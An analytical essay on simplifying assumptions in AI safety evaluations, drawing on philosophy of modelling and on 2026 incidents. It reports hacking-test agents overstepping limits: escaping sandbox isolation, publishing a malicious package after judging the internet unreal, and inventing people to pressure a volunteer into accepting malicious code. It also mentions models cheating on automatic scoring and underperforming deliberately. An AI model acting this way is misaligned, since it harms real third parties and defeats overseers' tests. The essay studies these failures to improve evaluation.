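The statement about the internet was different, because the people who wrote it thought it was true. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until the review. When they found out, Anthropic stopped its tests and Irregular disabled the affected evaluation. People respond this way to errors, and Mäki uses this kind of response to tell errors from idealizations. Irregular likewise attributes the matching name to "human oversight". Its engineers normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to anyone, but they missed this little-known website.

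Even a successful check could have gone out of date, because a website name that belongs to nobody when an engineer chooses it can later belong to a real business. Irregular now plans to check names again before each run. It also wants to agree in writing with its customers on how each test is set up, since the misunderstanding about the internet arose between two organisations that each thought they knew how the test was set up.

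An evaluator who discovers such a mistake has to work out which earlier results it affects. A commentary in the trade magazine SC Media argues that every run should have a dated record of its network access, targets and active safeguards. It suggests that customers should hear about a defect in the environment they used even if it was found during someone else's test. Otherwise a developer could keep relying on runs from an environment the evaluator knows is faulty.

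Anthropic deliberately switched off the filters and monitoring that accompany its released models, because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. It says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. The attacks are therefore poor evidence about the released products. But removing the safeguards was reasonable only if the test was sealed off, and it was not, so the attacks did real damage.

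### Isolation that the models broke

In the test that led to the Hugging Face incident, the isolation worked as designed until the models got past it through a previously unknown flaw. According to SC Media, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. Kumari writes that OpenAI describes the models as intensely focused on solving the evaluation and as trying to get at its solutions. OpenAI does not conclude that they recognised a test.

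An engineer could have found the open connection in Irregular's environment by trying to reach the internet from it before any model ran. The same check would have found nothing in OpenAI's test, which had no open connection.

OpenAI misjudged the models' abilities. An evaluator who seals off a hacking test assumes that the model isn't good enough at hacking to get out, and so has to be confident of an upper limit on its ability before the test has measured it. This was easier when models were plainly too weak to find new flaws in well-built software. Anthropic now argues that test environments should meet the same security standard as any other system in which its models run.

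### AISI's runs with the internet on

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download their own tools, as a human attacker would, and it had the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not approved, either against real people and organisations or with real outside services.

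In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a project volunteer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

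Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

These percentages don't reliably estimate what either model tends to do. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs can't count as separate samples because they influenced one another. That agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the challenge, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its run, reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

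AISI wrongly assumed what agents would do with access they had permission to use. No agent escaped from its sandbox or tried to. The assumption was nearly true one year and false by the next, although nobody had changed the test. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

AISI also made a mistake in the prompt for some runs, which led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. This may have encouraged it to overstep, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs with the correct instructions. The prompt named the networks they could attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but it gave no rules for using the open internet, because AISI had not thought that models with alignment training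 would need them.

AISI has since decided that its staff must justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also building finer controls on what agents can reach, and monitoring that can block actions during a test. A complete ban on internet access would make these tests safer but less informative. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can miss what a model would enable them to do.

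### When a model takes real people for part of a test

Awareness of being tested made models behave better in the tests for covert actions, but at least one model seems to have behaved worse in the hacking exercises because it mistakenly believed everything was simulated.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet. It reasoned that publishing its package would then be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was in 2026, and published the package. Taken at face value, this reasoning means that the model would have refrained if it had recognised that the internet was real. An evaluator who watched only its actions would overestimate its willingness to attack people it recognised as real.

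There are reasons not to take the reasoning at face value. Concluding that nothing was real allowed Mythos 5 to continue, and it never reconsidered that conclusion, even when real systems began to install the package. Anthropic says the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. AISI has not established when its agents thought they were in a test, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

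Opus 4.7 is a clearer counterexample. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Anthropic says at one point that models which did this assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but in its account of the incident it describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, a false belief may not explain the model's behaviour at all.

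The unreleased research model did stop when it recognised a real target, and Anthropic notes that it was also the newest of the three. This would fit a trend towards better behaviour in more advanced models, but the company acknowledges that three incidents in three different exercises are not a controlled comparison. An evaluator could make one by giving each model the same exercise in an environment that is actually sealed, with clear signs in half the runs that the target is real.

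A model that recognises a test may do more of whatever it thinks the test calls for, such as showing restraint in a test of honesty or persisting with an attack in a capture-the-flag exercise. This explanation fits the results of both the hacking exercises and the tests for covert actions. It could also account for OpenAI's finding about warnings, if models treat a warning in a test as just part of the test. Nobody has tested the explanation across all three settings. If this explanation is right, evaluators can't correct for test awareness by assuming that it always makes models look safer.

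It would also mean that a model's behaviour in recognised tests matters for real use, because models sometimes mistake real use for a test, as GPT-5.2 did with about 5% of real conversations. If a model in use makes this mistake for a share *b* of its tasks, the difference between the real rate of misbehaviour and the measured one becomes

(*a* − *b*) × (*y* − *x*).

Suppose a model attacks more freely when it thinks it is being tested and nothing is real. If it recognises tests more often than it mistakes real use for a test, the evaluation will overestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. The model will then be dangerous when it mistakes real use for a test, and an evaluator can reduce those mistakes only by making sure that the model can tell when the people it is dealing with are real.

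## Why a simplification is made and what it commits the designer to

In the hacking tests that went wrong in July 2026, AISI had switched off the developers' filters to find out the most that the models could do, although the public can't buy the models in that form. A team that tests a chatbot only in English usually has a more ordinary reason, such as the cost of translators. Both teams know that their tests differ from real use, but they have different reasons for thinking this is acceptable, so they need different evidence to defend their conclusions.

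### Reasons for assuming something false

Economists have argued about such reasons since at least 1953, when Milton Friedman defended theories that assume perfect competition. He held that a theory's assumptions can be false as long as it predicts well enough. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption. An economist who assumes that a country has no foreign trade could mean any of these:

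- Trade has too little effect on the result to matter (a negligibility assumption).
- The theory is only about countries without foreign trade (a domain assumption).
- Ignoring trade makes the theory easier to develop, and the economist can bring it back later (a heuristic assumption).

Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, refines this list. He separates effects that nobody can detect from effects too small to matter, and adds the assumption that several factors are negligible together. He replaces the domain assumption with an applicability assumption, which lets a theory apply wherever the factor is absent or makes little difference. He calls a heuristic assumption an "early-step" assumption because the economist makes it first and relaxes it later.

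Whether a factor is negligible depends on the purpose as well as the facts. Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, points out that an economist predicting inflation can ignore trade more safely in the United States than in Finland, which depends on it more. Ignoring trade is also safer in a rough forecast than in a precise one.

Sometimes a designer ignores a factor because the problem would otherwise be too hard. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, calls this a tractability assumption. One of his examples is Robert Solow's method for measuring productivity growth. Solow's formula needed firms' marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, but there were no data on it. Price equals marginal cost under perfect competition, so by assuming it, Solow could use prices instead.

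An evaluator who has measured how often a model refuses harmful requests sent as single messages in English can't calculate an overall refusal rate unless she also knows what share of harmful requests take that form and how often the model refuses the rest. If she assumes that all harmful requests take that form, she can use her measured rate as the overall rate without knowing either.

Assumptions made for tractability can distort trends as well as single figures. When the economist Robert Hall dropped the assumption of perfect competition, he concluded that it had made productivity growth appear to rise more in booms than it really does. Similarly, a developer whose model's refusal rate in English tests stays at 98% for three years may think that nothing has changed, even if many more users now write in other languages and the refusal rate in deployment has fallen.

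### What each reason claims about English-only prompts

Hindriks (2006), in *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, distinguishes an assumption such as "there is no foreign trade" from a further assumption about why it is acceptable to make it. The assumption about trade can often be false without doing any harm, but the one about why it is acceptable should be true. For an evaluator who tests only in English, this second assumption could take four forms:

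| Reason for using only English | What the evaluator claims | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Other languages change the refusal rate too little to affect the decision | Refusal rates in those languages, or records showing that hardly anyone uses them |
| Applicability | The result holds for products whose users write in English | Records of the languages that a product's users write in |
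| Early step | A later version will include other languages | The later version |
| Tractability | Testing more languages would have been impossible or much harder | Costs, or a shortage of people who can write and grade the prompts |

The negligibility claim is the hardest to support. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in English and 96% in Amharic, so it fails twice as often in Amharic. An evaluator who sends 500 requests in each language will miss this difference about half the time, by the usual standard of statistical significance. Finding no significant effect of language would show only that her test didn't detect one. For a developer expecting a million harmful requests, the extra two percentage points could mean 20,000 more failures.

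Mäki's point about several factors also applies here. An evaluator might leave out languages, long conversations, tools and memory because each lowers the refusal rate by only half a percentage point. If the effects add up, the four together lower it from 98% to 96%, which again doubles the failures.

An evaluator who can't support a negligibility claim can make an applicability claim instead. In the earlier example, limiting the 98% figure to single messages in English turned a false claim into a true one. The narrower claim covers 70% of the harmful requests but only 19% of the failures. Out of every 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 14 of the 700 single English messages and 60 of the other 300, for a total of 74.

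Mäki argues that only claims of negligibility and applicability can justify a false assumption by themselves, because their truth depends partly on the thing under study. Whether an early-step or tractability claim is true depends only on how researchers work. An evaluator who truthfully says she used English to save money has explained her choice but given no reason to trust the result in Amharic. Mäki mentions similar explanations, such as that a simpler model is easier to teach or more likely to get into a particular journal.

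Hindriks and Mäki disagree about whether a tractability assumption should later be relaxed. Hindriks thinks that anyone who wants a true theory will want to relax it, because such assumptions aren't even approximately true. Mäki replies that a factor someone ignored for convenience may turn out to be negligible. Mäki's point seems right for evaluations. If the evaluator later tests ten languages and finds the same refusal rate in all of them, she can go back to using only English because the tests found no difference, not just because it costs less.

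Musgrave suspected that a negligibility assumption can turn into a domain assumption and then a heuristic one under criticism, without anyone noticing. Suppose a benchmark team claims that language hardly affects refusals, and a critic shows that the model refuses much less often in Amharic. The team replies that the benchmark was only ever about English. When someone points out that the model is sold in Ethiopia, the team describes English as a first step. The team has now given up the claim that made the benchmark useful to the developer, but the headline figure is still 98% and each reply sounds reasonable.

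### Making a test easier on purpose

AISI says that it removes the filters to assess models' maximum capability, and that this has been common practice in testing the most advanced ones. None of the earlier reasons explains this choice, since AISI didn't think the filters had no effect and could have left them on.

Removing the filters makes the task easier for the model, so if it fails anyway, it would presumably also fail with the filters on. This is a bounding test, which is made easier than reality to put an upper limit on what the model can do.

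Developers use bounding tests to argue that a system can't cause a particular harm, even without safeguards. This is called an inability argument, and it can form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that lists several dangerous capabilities and offers evidence that the system lacks each one.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed inability argument for hacking. The developer starts with the easiest ways the model could help someone do harm, such as helping a person without technical skills attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. It then chooses test tasks that stand in for this harm, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and measures how well people at each skill level do on them. Finally, the developer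 has to show that the model can't raise the unskilled person to the apprentice's level on those tasks.

The reasoning behind a bounding test has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The test is at least as easy as the real task in every respect that matters.
2. A system that can't do the easier task can't do the harder one.
3. The system did as well in the test as it is able to.
4. The system failed the test.
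5. Therefore, it can't do the real task.

It is hard to make a test easier in every respect, because an evaluator can remove all the obstacles and still leave out help that real attackers may have, such as colleagues, better tools and more time. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a government could train a model further on its secret collection of software flaws, which the evaluator can't do. A test also can't include a type of attack that nobody has thought of. For those attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring the model after release, though they acknowledge that harm could happen too fast for this and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

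Limits on computing can also make a test harder than real use. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes short hacking tasks in which each model gets only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI uses this limit to keep results comparable over time, but says it understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and also solved the sixth every time without it. A low score under such a limit would be weak evidence that a model can't do the tasks.

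The claim that a model that fails an easy task will also fail a harder one assumes that models and people find the same things difficult. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. Long tasks raise a related problem, because a model that fails an early stage never attempts the later ones. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on the technology that runs physical equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking that technology.

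To show that a test measured the most a model can do, an evaluator has to try different prompts, give the model tools and train it on similar tasks. Goemans and colleagues recommend continuing until the model stops failing for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. They also recommend setting the danger threshold low, so that a model that scores below it wouldn't become dangerous after a modest improvement following release. Even then, the model may be underperforming deliberately, as some models have in experiments.

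Even repeated failure may not show that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all of 10 attempts, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who could try without limit would soon succeed. The evaluator also needs to show that the developer didn't choose tasks at which the model was weak. Goemans and colleagues name this as a risk when a company wants to release its product.

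If all the premises are true, the argument works, but only when the model fails. A model that passes an easier test might or might not pass the harder one. Because the test is simplified, a low score is reassuring but a high score is hard to interpret. To prove that a model could do a real task, an evaluator would have to make the test at least as hard as the task.

A safety case's conclusion also has a limited scope. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition in which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Goemans and colleagues likewise want developers to specify how they will release the model. A developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so the safety case for such a model has to anticipate more of what might happen later.

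### A simulated attack with no defenders

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and expects the model would have done better with more.

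The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody is defending it, it lacks some common security software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would trigger an alert. As long as every model failed, these simplifications strengthened the case that models couldn't take over a well-defended network on their own. Mythos Preview's success removed that reassurance, but didn't show that the model could beat real defenders.

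AISI kept its conclusion within these limits. It says Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once the model has network access, but that AISI can't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. In Mäki's terms, this is an applicability claim. People may disagree about whether the missing defenders are an omission or a false assumption, but AISI's claim would still be true if every large company had excellent defenders.

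Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and that GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference at least as large as 3 versus 6 would still arise by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement.

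These results came only about a month after the first, and AISI notes that a new version of the same model can change its estimates considerably. A developer who had used the April failure at Cooling Tower to argue that Mythos Preview could not carry out such an attack would have needed a new argument by May.

In July, AISI reported that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, had performed about as well on AISI's simulated networks as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Testing an open-weight model without a developer's filters is realistic, because people who run it themselves don't have to use the filters.

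In both April and May, AISI said it planned to add active defences to its simulations. This makes their absence an early-step assumption as well as a limit on scope. Mäki notes that a promise to relax an assumption is not straightforwardly true or false when someone makes it, so readers have to wait for the later version. No summary in AISI's list of blog posts up to 26 October 2026 mentions results from a defended simulation. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's tests of models on a real system, its own cloud platform, but the models were looking for mistakes in how engineers had set the platform up rather than carrying out an attack while someone tried to stop it.

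### Novices in a biology laboratory

Models do better than experts on some written tests of biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether they can also help beginners in a laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

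In the main result, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%).

The researchers made several parts of the work easier than they would be in reality. Besides removing the classifiers, they gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, so nobody had to set one up or obtain materials. They simplified some tasks, especially the DNA assembly, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. They also gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. If this had been a bounding test, the low success rate would look reassuring.

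But other conditions made the work harder than it would be in reality. Participants couldn't email anybody, post questions online or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks. They also had no access to specialised biology models, which Hong and colleagues say now make fewer errors. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and newer models could help more.

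The participants also may not have got the best out of the models. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells partly depends on looking at them. Some hardly used the models at all. People who used them more didn't do better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped, but training in how to use the models could have.

The trial was also too small to show that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about three quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

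The results showed signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. More of the people with models also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task (range 0.74 to 2.62). Somebody with more than eight weeks might have turned this progress into a finished result.

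The experts the researchers consulted misjudged which parts would be difficult. They expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The other two central tasks were harder than expected. An evaluator who can't tell which tasks are easy can't be sure that a bounding test is easier than reality.

Written tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench leave out laboratory work, so nobody has to carry out the model's advice. Specialists write the questions in technical language, so the model doesn't have to work out what a confused beginner needs to know. A low score would still be reassuring despite these simplifications, because a model that knew little virology probably couldn't teach it. But the models now score highly, and a high score doesn't show that they can help a novice.

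The trial suggests what the written tests miss. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the knowledge to recognise such mistakes or ask the right follow-up questions. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping less, while those without them increasingly believed models would have helped.

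### Tidy tasks and automatic scores

METR measures the length of the programming tasks that models can complete reliably, where length is the time a skilled person would take. From METR's results, AISI estimates that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. In February 2026, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for its own short hacking tasks. Tasks in such tests tend to have a clear goal and little around them that changes or gets in the way. AISI's tasks are self-contained, and Goemans and colleagues point out that capture-the-flag exercises are easy to score automatically because the model either captures the flag or doesn't.

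In March 2025, METR rated how messy its own tasks were to examine the effect of tidiness. Models did worse on the messier tasks but had improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks alike. Someone measuring how fast models are improving could therefore ignore tidiness, but someone judging whether a model can do a particular job could not. Even the finding about the rate may not hold for much ordinary work, which is messier than METR's messiest tasks.

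Automatic scoring simplifies a task further, since it leaves out whatever a program can't check. In August 2025 METR reported that an AI agent's code could pass a software project's automatic tests and still need more work before the project could use it. Models can also get a high score by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

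In a bounding test, a program that accepts incorrect solutions can only raise the model's score, so the error matters little if the model fails anyway. If the model passes, the evaluator has to read the transcripts to find out whether it solved the task or cheated. A program that rejects correct solutions is more dangerous for an inability argument, because it understates what the model can do and the evaluator may conclude that the model is safe.

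## Where an omission becomes a false assumption

AISI's simulated company network has no defenders. One evaluator might say that AISI left them out, and another that it assumed companies have none. Under the retraction test, the answer to such disputes depends on what someone claims based on the result. But several philosophers, writing about theories of justice, biology and economics, doubt that anyone can separate omissions from false assumptions so neatly, and most of their objections apply to safety tests too.

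### A dilemma about models of society

In 2005 the philosopher Charles Mills attacked theories of justice that start from an imagined ideal society. He relied on O'Neill's distinction and had no quarrel with abstraction. His complaint was that these theories idealize, for instance by pretending that society has treated women as equals, and so help to keep real oppression out of sight. Hancox-Li (2017), in *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice*, replied that the distinction can't support this complaint. His argument is a dilemma, which we can set out in steps:

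1. Every model of a society leaves out some real causes.
2. Leaving out a real cause either always introduces a falsehood or only sometimes does.
3. If it always does, every model in political theory idealizes, including the ones Mills would prefer.
4. If it only sometimes does, the difference depends on whether the missing cause matters for the model's purpose. The same omission can then be harmless for one purpose and a falsehood for another.
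5. Either way, nobody can reject a theory just because it idealizes.

One of the models he cites is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two kinds of counters sit on a board, and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours are its own kind. Even if every counter would stay put when in a local minority, the board tends to separate into blocks. The model leaves out landlords, banks and housing laws.

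Suppose a researcher uses the board to show that mild preferences can be enough to produce segregation. Her conclusion stands even though real banks have refused loans to Black families. But if she uses the same board to explain why a particular city is segregated, she is assuming that banks and landlords had little to do with it, which may be badly wrong.

Hancox-Li discusses a less familiar model in which players from a majority and a minority group repeatedly bargain over joint work. Minority players come to prefer working with one another, much as women do in several academic fields. The players learn only from earlier rounds, whereas real women learned about gender at home and at school. He calls the model silent about these sources of learning. But in a passage that Táíwò (2022) quotes in *Uncommon Features*, he admits that he finds it hard to tell such silence from a falsehood. He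 suggests that perhaps only speakers and texts can literally be silent.

An evaluator can reply by accepting step 4 and stating the purpose. Whether a rope is strong enough depends on the load, but once someone specifies the load, the question has a factual answer. Whether Schelling's board is adequate also has a factual answer once the researcher says what she wants to show with it. The dilemma is therefore a bigger problem for Mills, who wanted to reject a whole family of theories at once, than for an evaluator who has to judge one claim about one chatbot.

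This reply works less well for benchmarks. A benchmark's designers can state their purpose, but other people will use the scores for other purposes, and an omission that was harmless for the designers may not be harmless for them.

People also don't always know which features matter for a purpose. Sánchez-Dorado argues that scientists often find out what is relevant only by building the model, whereas the usual account of abstraction assumes they already know what is irrelevant and leave it out. The experts who expected novices to struggle with growing cells didn't know in advance what was relevant either. An evaluator may therefore have to run further tests to tell whether an omission was harmless. This makes the line between a harmless omission and a false assumption hard to find, but doesn't show that no such line exists.

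### Removing one thing can change the rest

Sánchez-Dorado quotes a different objection from the philosopher Collin Rice, who holds that leaving out some features will almost always distort others. For example, a biologist who leaves the environment out of an account of how an organism develops also misrepresents what the genes contribute.

Sánchez-Dorado's own example is Marie Tharp, who mapped the floor of the Atlantic in the 1950s with her colleague Bruce Heezen. Working from echo soundings, Tharp found a rift valley along an underwater mountain range, which later helped persuade geologists that continents move. Her map leaves out the water, but she also had to decide what the drained seabed would look like. She drew shadows as though the sun were shining on the mountains. She exaggerated heights by a factor of 40 relative to distances, so that a mountain 2 kilometres high and 80 kilometres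 wide would look as tall as it was broad. She and her colleagues made educated guesses about areas where no ship had taken soundings.

Sánchez-Dorado says the map's omission and its falsehoods are hard to separate, because Tharp could draw the shadows only after she had removed the water. This is true of the map, but it doesn't make leaving out the water a falsehood. Tharp could have published her soundings as a table of depths, which would also have left out the water but had no shadows or exaggerated mountains. She introduced the falsehoods because she wanted a picture, and a picture has to give a mountain a particular appearance.

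A test run has to use some language and some number of defenders, even if that number is zero, whereas a written claim about the test can leave out either detail. The objection from dependence is therefore stronger against test set-ups than against the claims people make about them.

Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, develops the objection further. Philosophers often defend a simplified model by saying that its accurate parts do the work and its false parts distort only what doesn't matter. Rice points out that this defence needs three assumptions:

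- The real system divides into features that matter for the result and features that don't.
- The model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, and one can tell what each contributes.
- The accurate parts correspond to the features that matter, and the inaccurate parts distort only the others.

He doesn't dispute the first but argues that the other two often fail. One of his examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics. If two variants of a gene have frequencies *p* and *q*, the model predicts that pairs of them will appear in the next generation in the proportions *p*², 2*pq* and *q*². With *p* at 0.6, these are 36%, 48% and 16%. The model assumes an infinitely large population that mates at random, without mutation, selection or migration. These assumptions concern features that matter. In a population of 50, for example, chance alone would typically shift a frequency of 0.6 by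 about 0.05 in a single generation. But a biologist can't drop the assumption of an infinite population and keep the rest of the model, because its fixed proportions depend on that assumption. Biologists have models of small populations, but those predict a range of outcomes.

Rice also argues that nobody can say which parts of the ideal gas law are accurate, since its mathematics depends on treating molecules as if they took up no space and exerted no forces on each other. This seems too pessimistic. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected the law for both by adjusting the pressure and the volume, and he kept its general form. Rice allows that some models can perhaps be divided in the way he describes, so we have to look at each case.

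Refusal rates can be measured separately for each language. The 98% refusal rate for single messages in English stays correct however the model responds in Amharic, so an evaluator can keep it and add a rate for Amharic later.

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on an undefended network, and subtracting an allowance for defenders wouldn't correct that figure. A model that nobody is watching can try every password and scan every machine at once. Against defenders it would have to move slowly and hide, so it might take a different route from the start.

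### Why the missing conditions are hard to put back

*Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan, 2019) argues that researchers can rarely remove an idealization by reversing the steps that introduced it, although philosophers have mostly described the process that way. Researchers who try usually find that they have to build something new. An evaluator who wants to repair an omission is therefore unlikely to succeed by adding the missing conditions one by one, as the physics student did with friction.

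Part of the difficulty is that people simplify in several ways at once. Knuuttila and Morgan use the economist Marcel Boumans's division of the phrase "other things being equal" into three conditions. Some factors affect the result but are left out of the model, some are present in reality but small enough to neglect, and some are in the model but held constant. A safety test might leave out defenders, neglect the rare user who uploads a damaged file, and hold the temperature setting at zero. To correct for the fixed temperature, an evaluator needs to know how the setting varies in use, while accounting for the missing defenders may require her to deal with factors that depend on one another.

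Suppose a model wrongly helps with 2% of harmful requests in short English conversations, 6% in short Amharic ones and 8% in long English ones. An evaluator who assumes the two effects are independent will add both increases to the original rate and predict 2 + 4 + 6 = 12% for long Amharic conversations. But if the model's weaker grasp of Amharic also makes it lose track of long conversations more easily, the real rate could be 30%. She could not predict the extra 18 points from her three results.

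To find them, she has to test conditions in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With eight conditions that each have two settings, changing one at a time would take nine tests, including the original, while testing every combination would take 256. The researchers in the Oxford trial had a milder form of this problem, since the share of the gap that each assumption explained depended on the order in which they replaced the assumptions.

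Restoring an omitted condition can also require changing how the test works. Knuuttila and Morgan observe that economists choose a mathematical form partly because it makes the parts of a model work together, and the model may fail without it. AISI can score an attack on an undefended network by counting completed steps. If defenders could remove the attacker, AISI would also have to record how soon they noticed the attack and how much damage the AI model had done by then.

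Sometimes the missing thing is hard even to specify. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an imaginary "economic man" with perfect knowledge and foresight. Knight later remarked that such a man was really a slot machine, with no intelligence at all, since he never had to work anything out. To make him realistic, an economist would have to remove his perfect foresight and also give him the ability to reason without it. Adding defenders to a network is similar, because the evaluator has to supply people or software that can notice something odd and decide what to do, and has to choose how good they are at it.

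A fix that works in one place may not work in another. Knuuttila and Morgan mention field experiments on reducing poverty, which often succeed at one site and disappoint at another. Similarly, we would learn little about a hospital's security team from an evaluation whose defenders were modelled on a bank's.

Knuuttila and Morgan concede that reversing a simplification is most plausible when a model works like an experiment, and a safety test is an experiment. AISI could switch the developers' filters back on and rerun the same attack that afternoon. Knuuttila and Morgan's argument also concerns how much work a repair takes, not whether the original simplification was an omission or a false assumption. Leaving out a plane's colour would still be an omission even if measuring it took ten years. But their argument does count against an evaluator who excuses a gap by saying that someone can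 always fill it in later.

### Whether a missing property leaves its opposite behind

Ducheyne (2007) tried to define abstraction and idealization exactly in *Abstraction vs. Idealization*, and Nicholaos Jones examined his definitions the following year. On these definitions, we abstract from a property of a real thing if our model leaves it out. We idealize the property if the model replaces it with a different one that the real thing lacks. Every idealization is then also an abstraction, so the two terms differ only if some abstractions aren't idealizations.

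As the temperature example showed, there would be no such abstractions if leaving out a property meant including its opposite. Jones also assumes that nothing has both a property and its opposite, since he considers it implausible that contradictions can be true of physical things. Anyone who wants to keep the distinction therefore has to hold that a model can lack a property without gaining its opposite. Jones notes that this is so on David Armstrong's theory of properties, because a property has to play some causal role and there are no negative properties. Being white can cause something, but "being not white" isn't a property, so a model can't gain it by leaving out whiteness.

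Armstrong's theory preserves the distinction between abstraction and idealization for written descriptions but doesn't help much with test runs. Jones takes properties to be definite amounts, such as a mass of 260 grams, or the negations of such amounts. Zero is also an amount, so if a bank has five security analysts on duty and the simulated network has none, the network replaces the real number with a different one. We don't need negative properties to say so. The network therefore idealizes the bank by Ducheyne's definition. A written description of the bank that doesn't mention its analysts only abstracts from them.

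Levy's account avoids the puzzle because it depends only on which of two descriptions is less informative. As a result, it can't be used to judge a single test without another description to compare it with.

Demetris Portides argues that abstraction and idealization are two ways of applying the same mental process, selective attention, so he would not look for the line between them in finished models. A physicist who attends only to the force that pulls a pendulum back towards the middle will describe one that swings forever, but if she also attends to the air, she will describe one that slows down. This is a believable account of how people simplify, and it explains why the two so often appear together. But someone reading a published result can't see what the evaluator was attending to. Two evaluators who attended to the same things could also make different claims afterwards, one true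 and the other false.

### Blaming the inference

Táíwò argues that much of the criticism of ideal theory blames models for mistakes people make when they draw conclusions from them. He calls these conclusions model-to-world inferences. His main example is the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who proposed that African states should govern by consensus instead of through competing parties. Wiredu drew mostly on the history of the Ashanti, in what is now Ghana, and didn't discuss relations between Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda. A reader would be wrong to conclude that Wiredu thought those relations unimportant. Táíwò reads him as leaving out particular histories because he wanted principles that could guide a whole continent.

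Which inferences are reasonable depends on what the model is for. Táíwò distinguishes four aims: describing something accurately, predicting what it will do, guiding action, and working out what our goals should be. A model can guide action well while describing the world badly. In his example, a campaign team runs an advertisement because its model predicts that the ad will win over undecided voters. The ad raises the candidate's share of the vote, but only by persuading people who had already decided to turn out.

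The same thing can happen with an English-only refusal test. Suppose one version of a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in the test and 92% in use, while another refuses 95% in the test and 88% in use. Both test scores overstate how often the model refuses in use, but a developer who picks the version with the higher score still picks the safer one.

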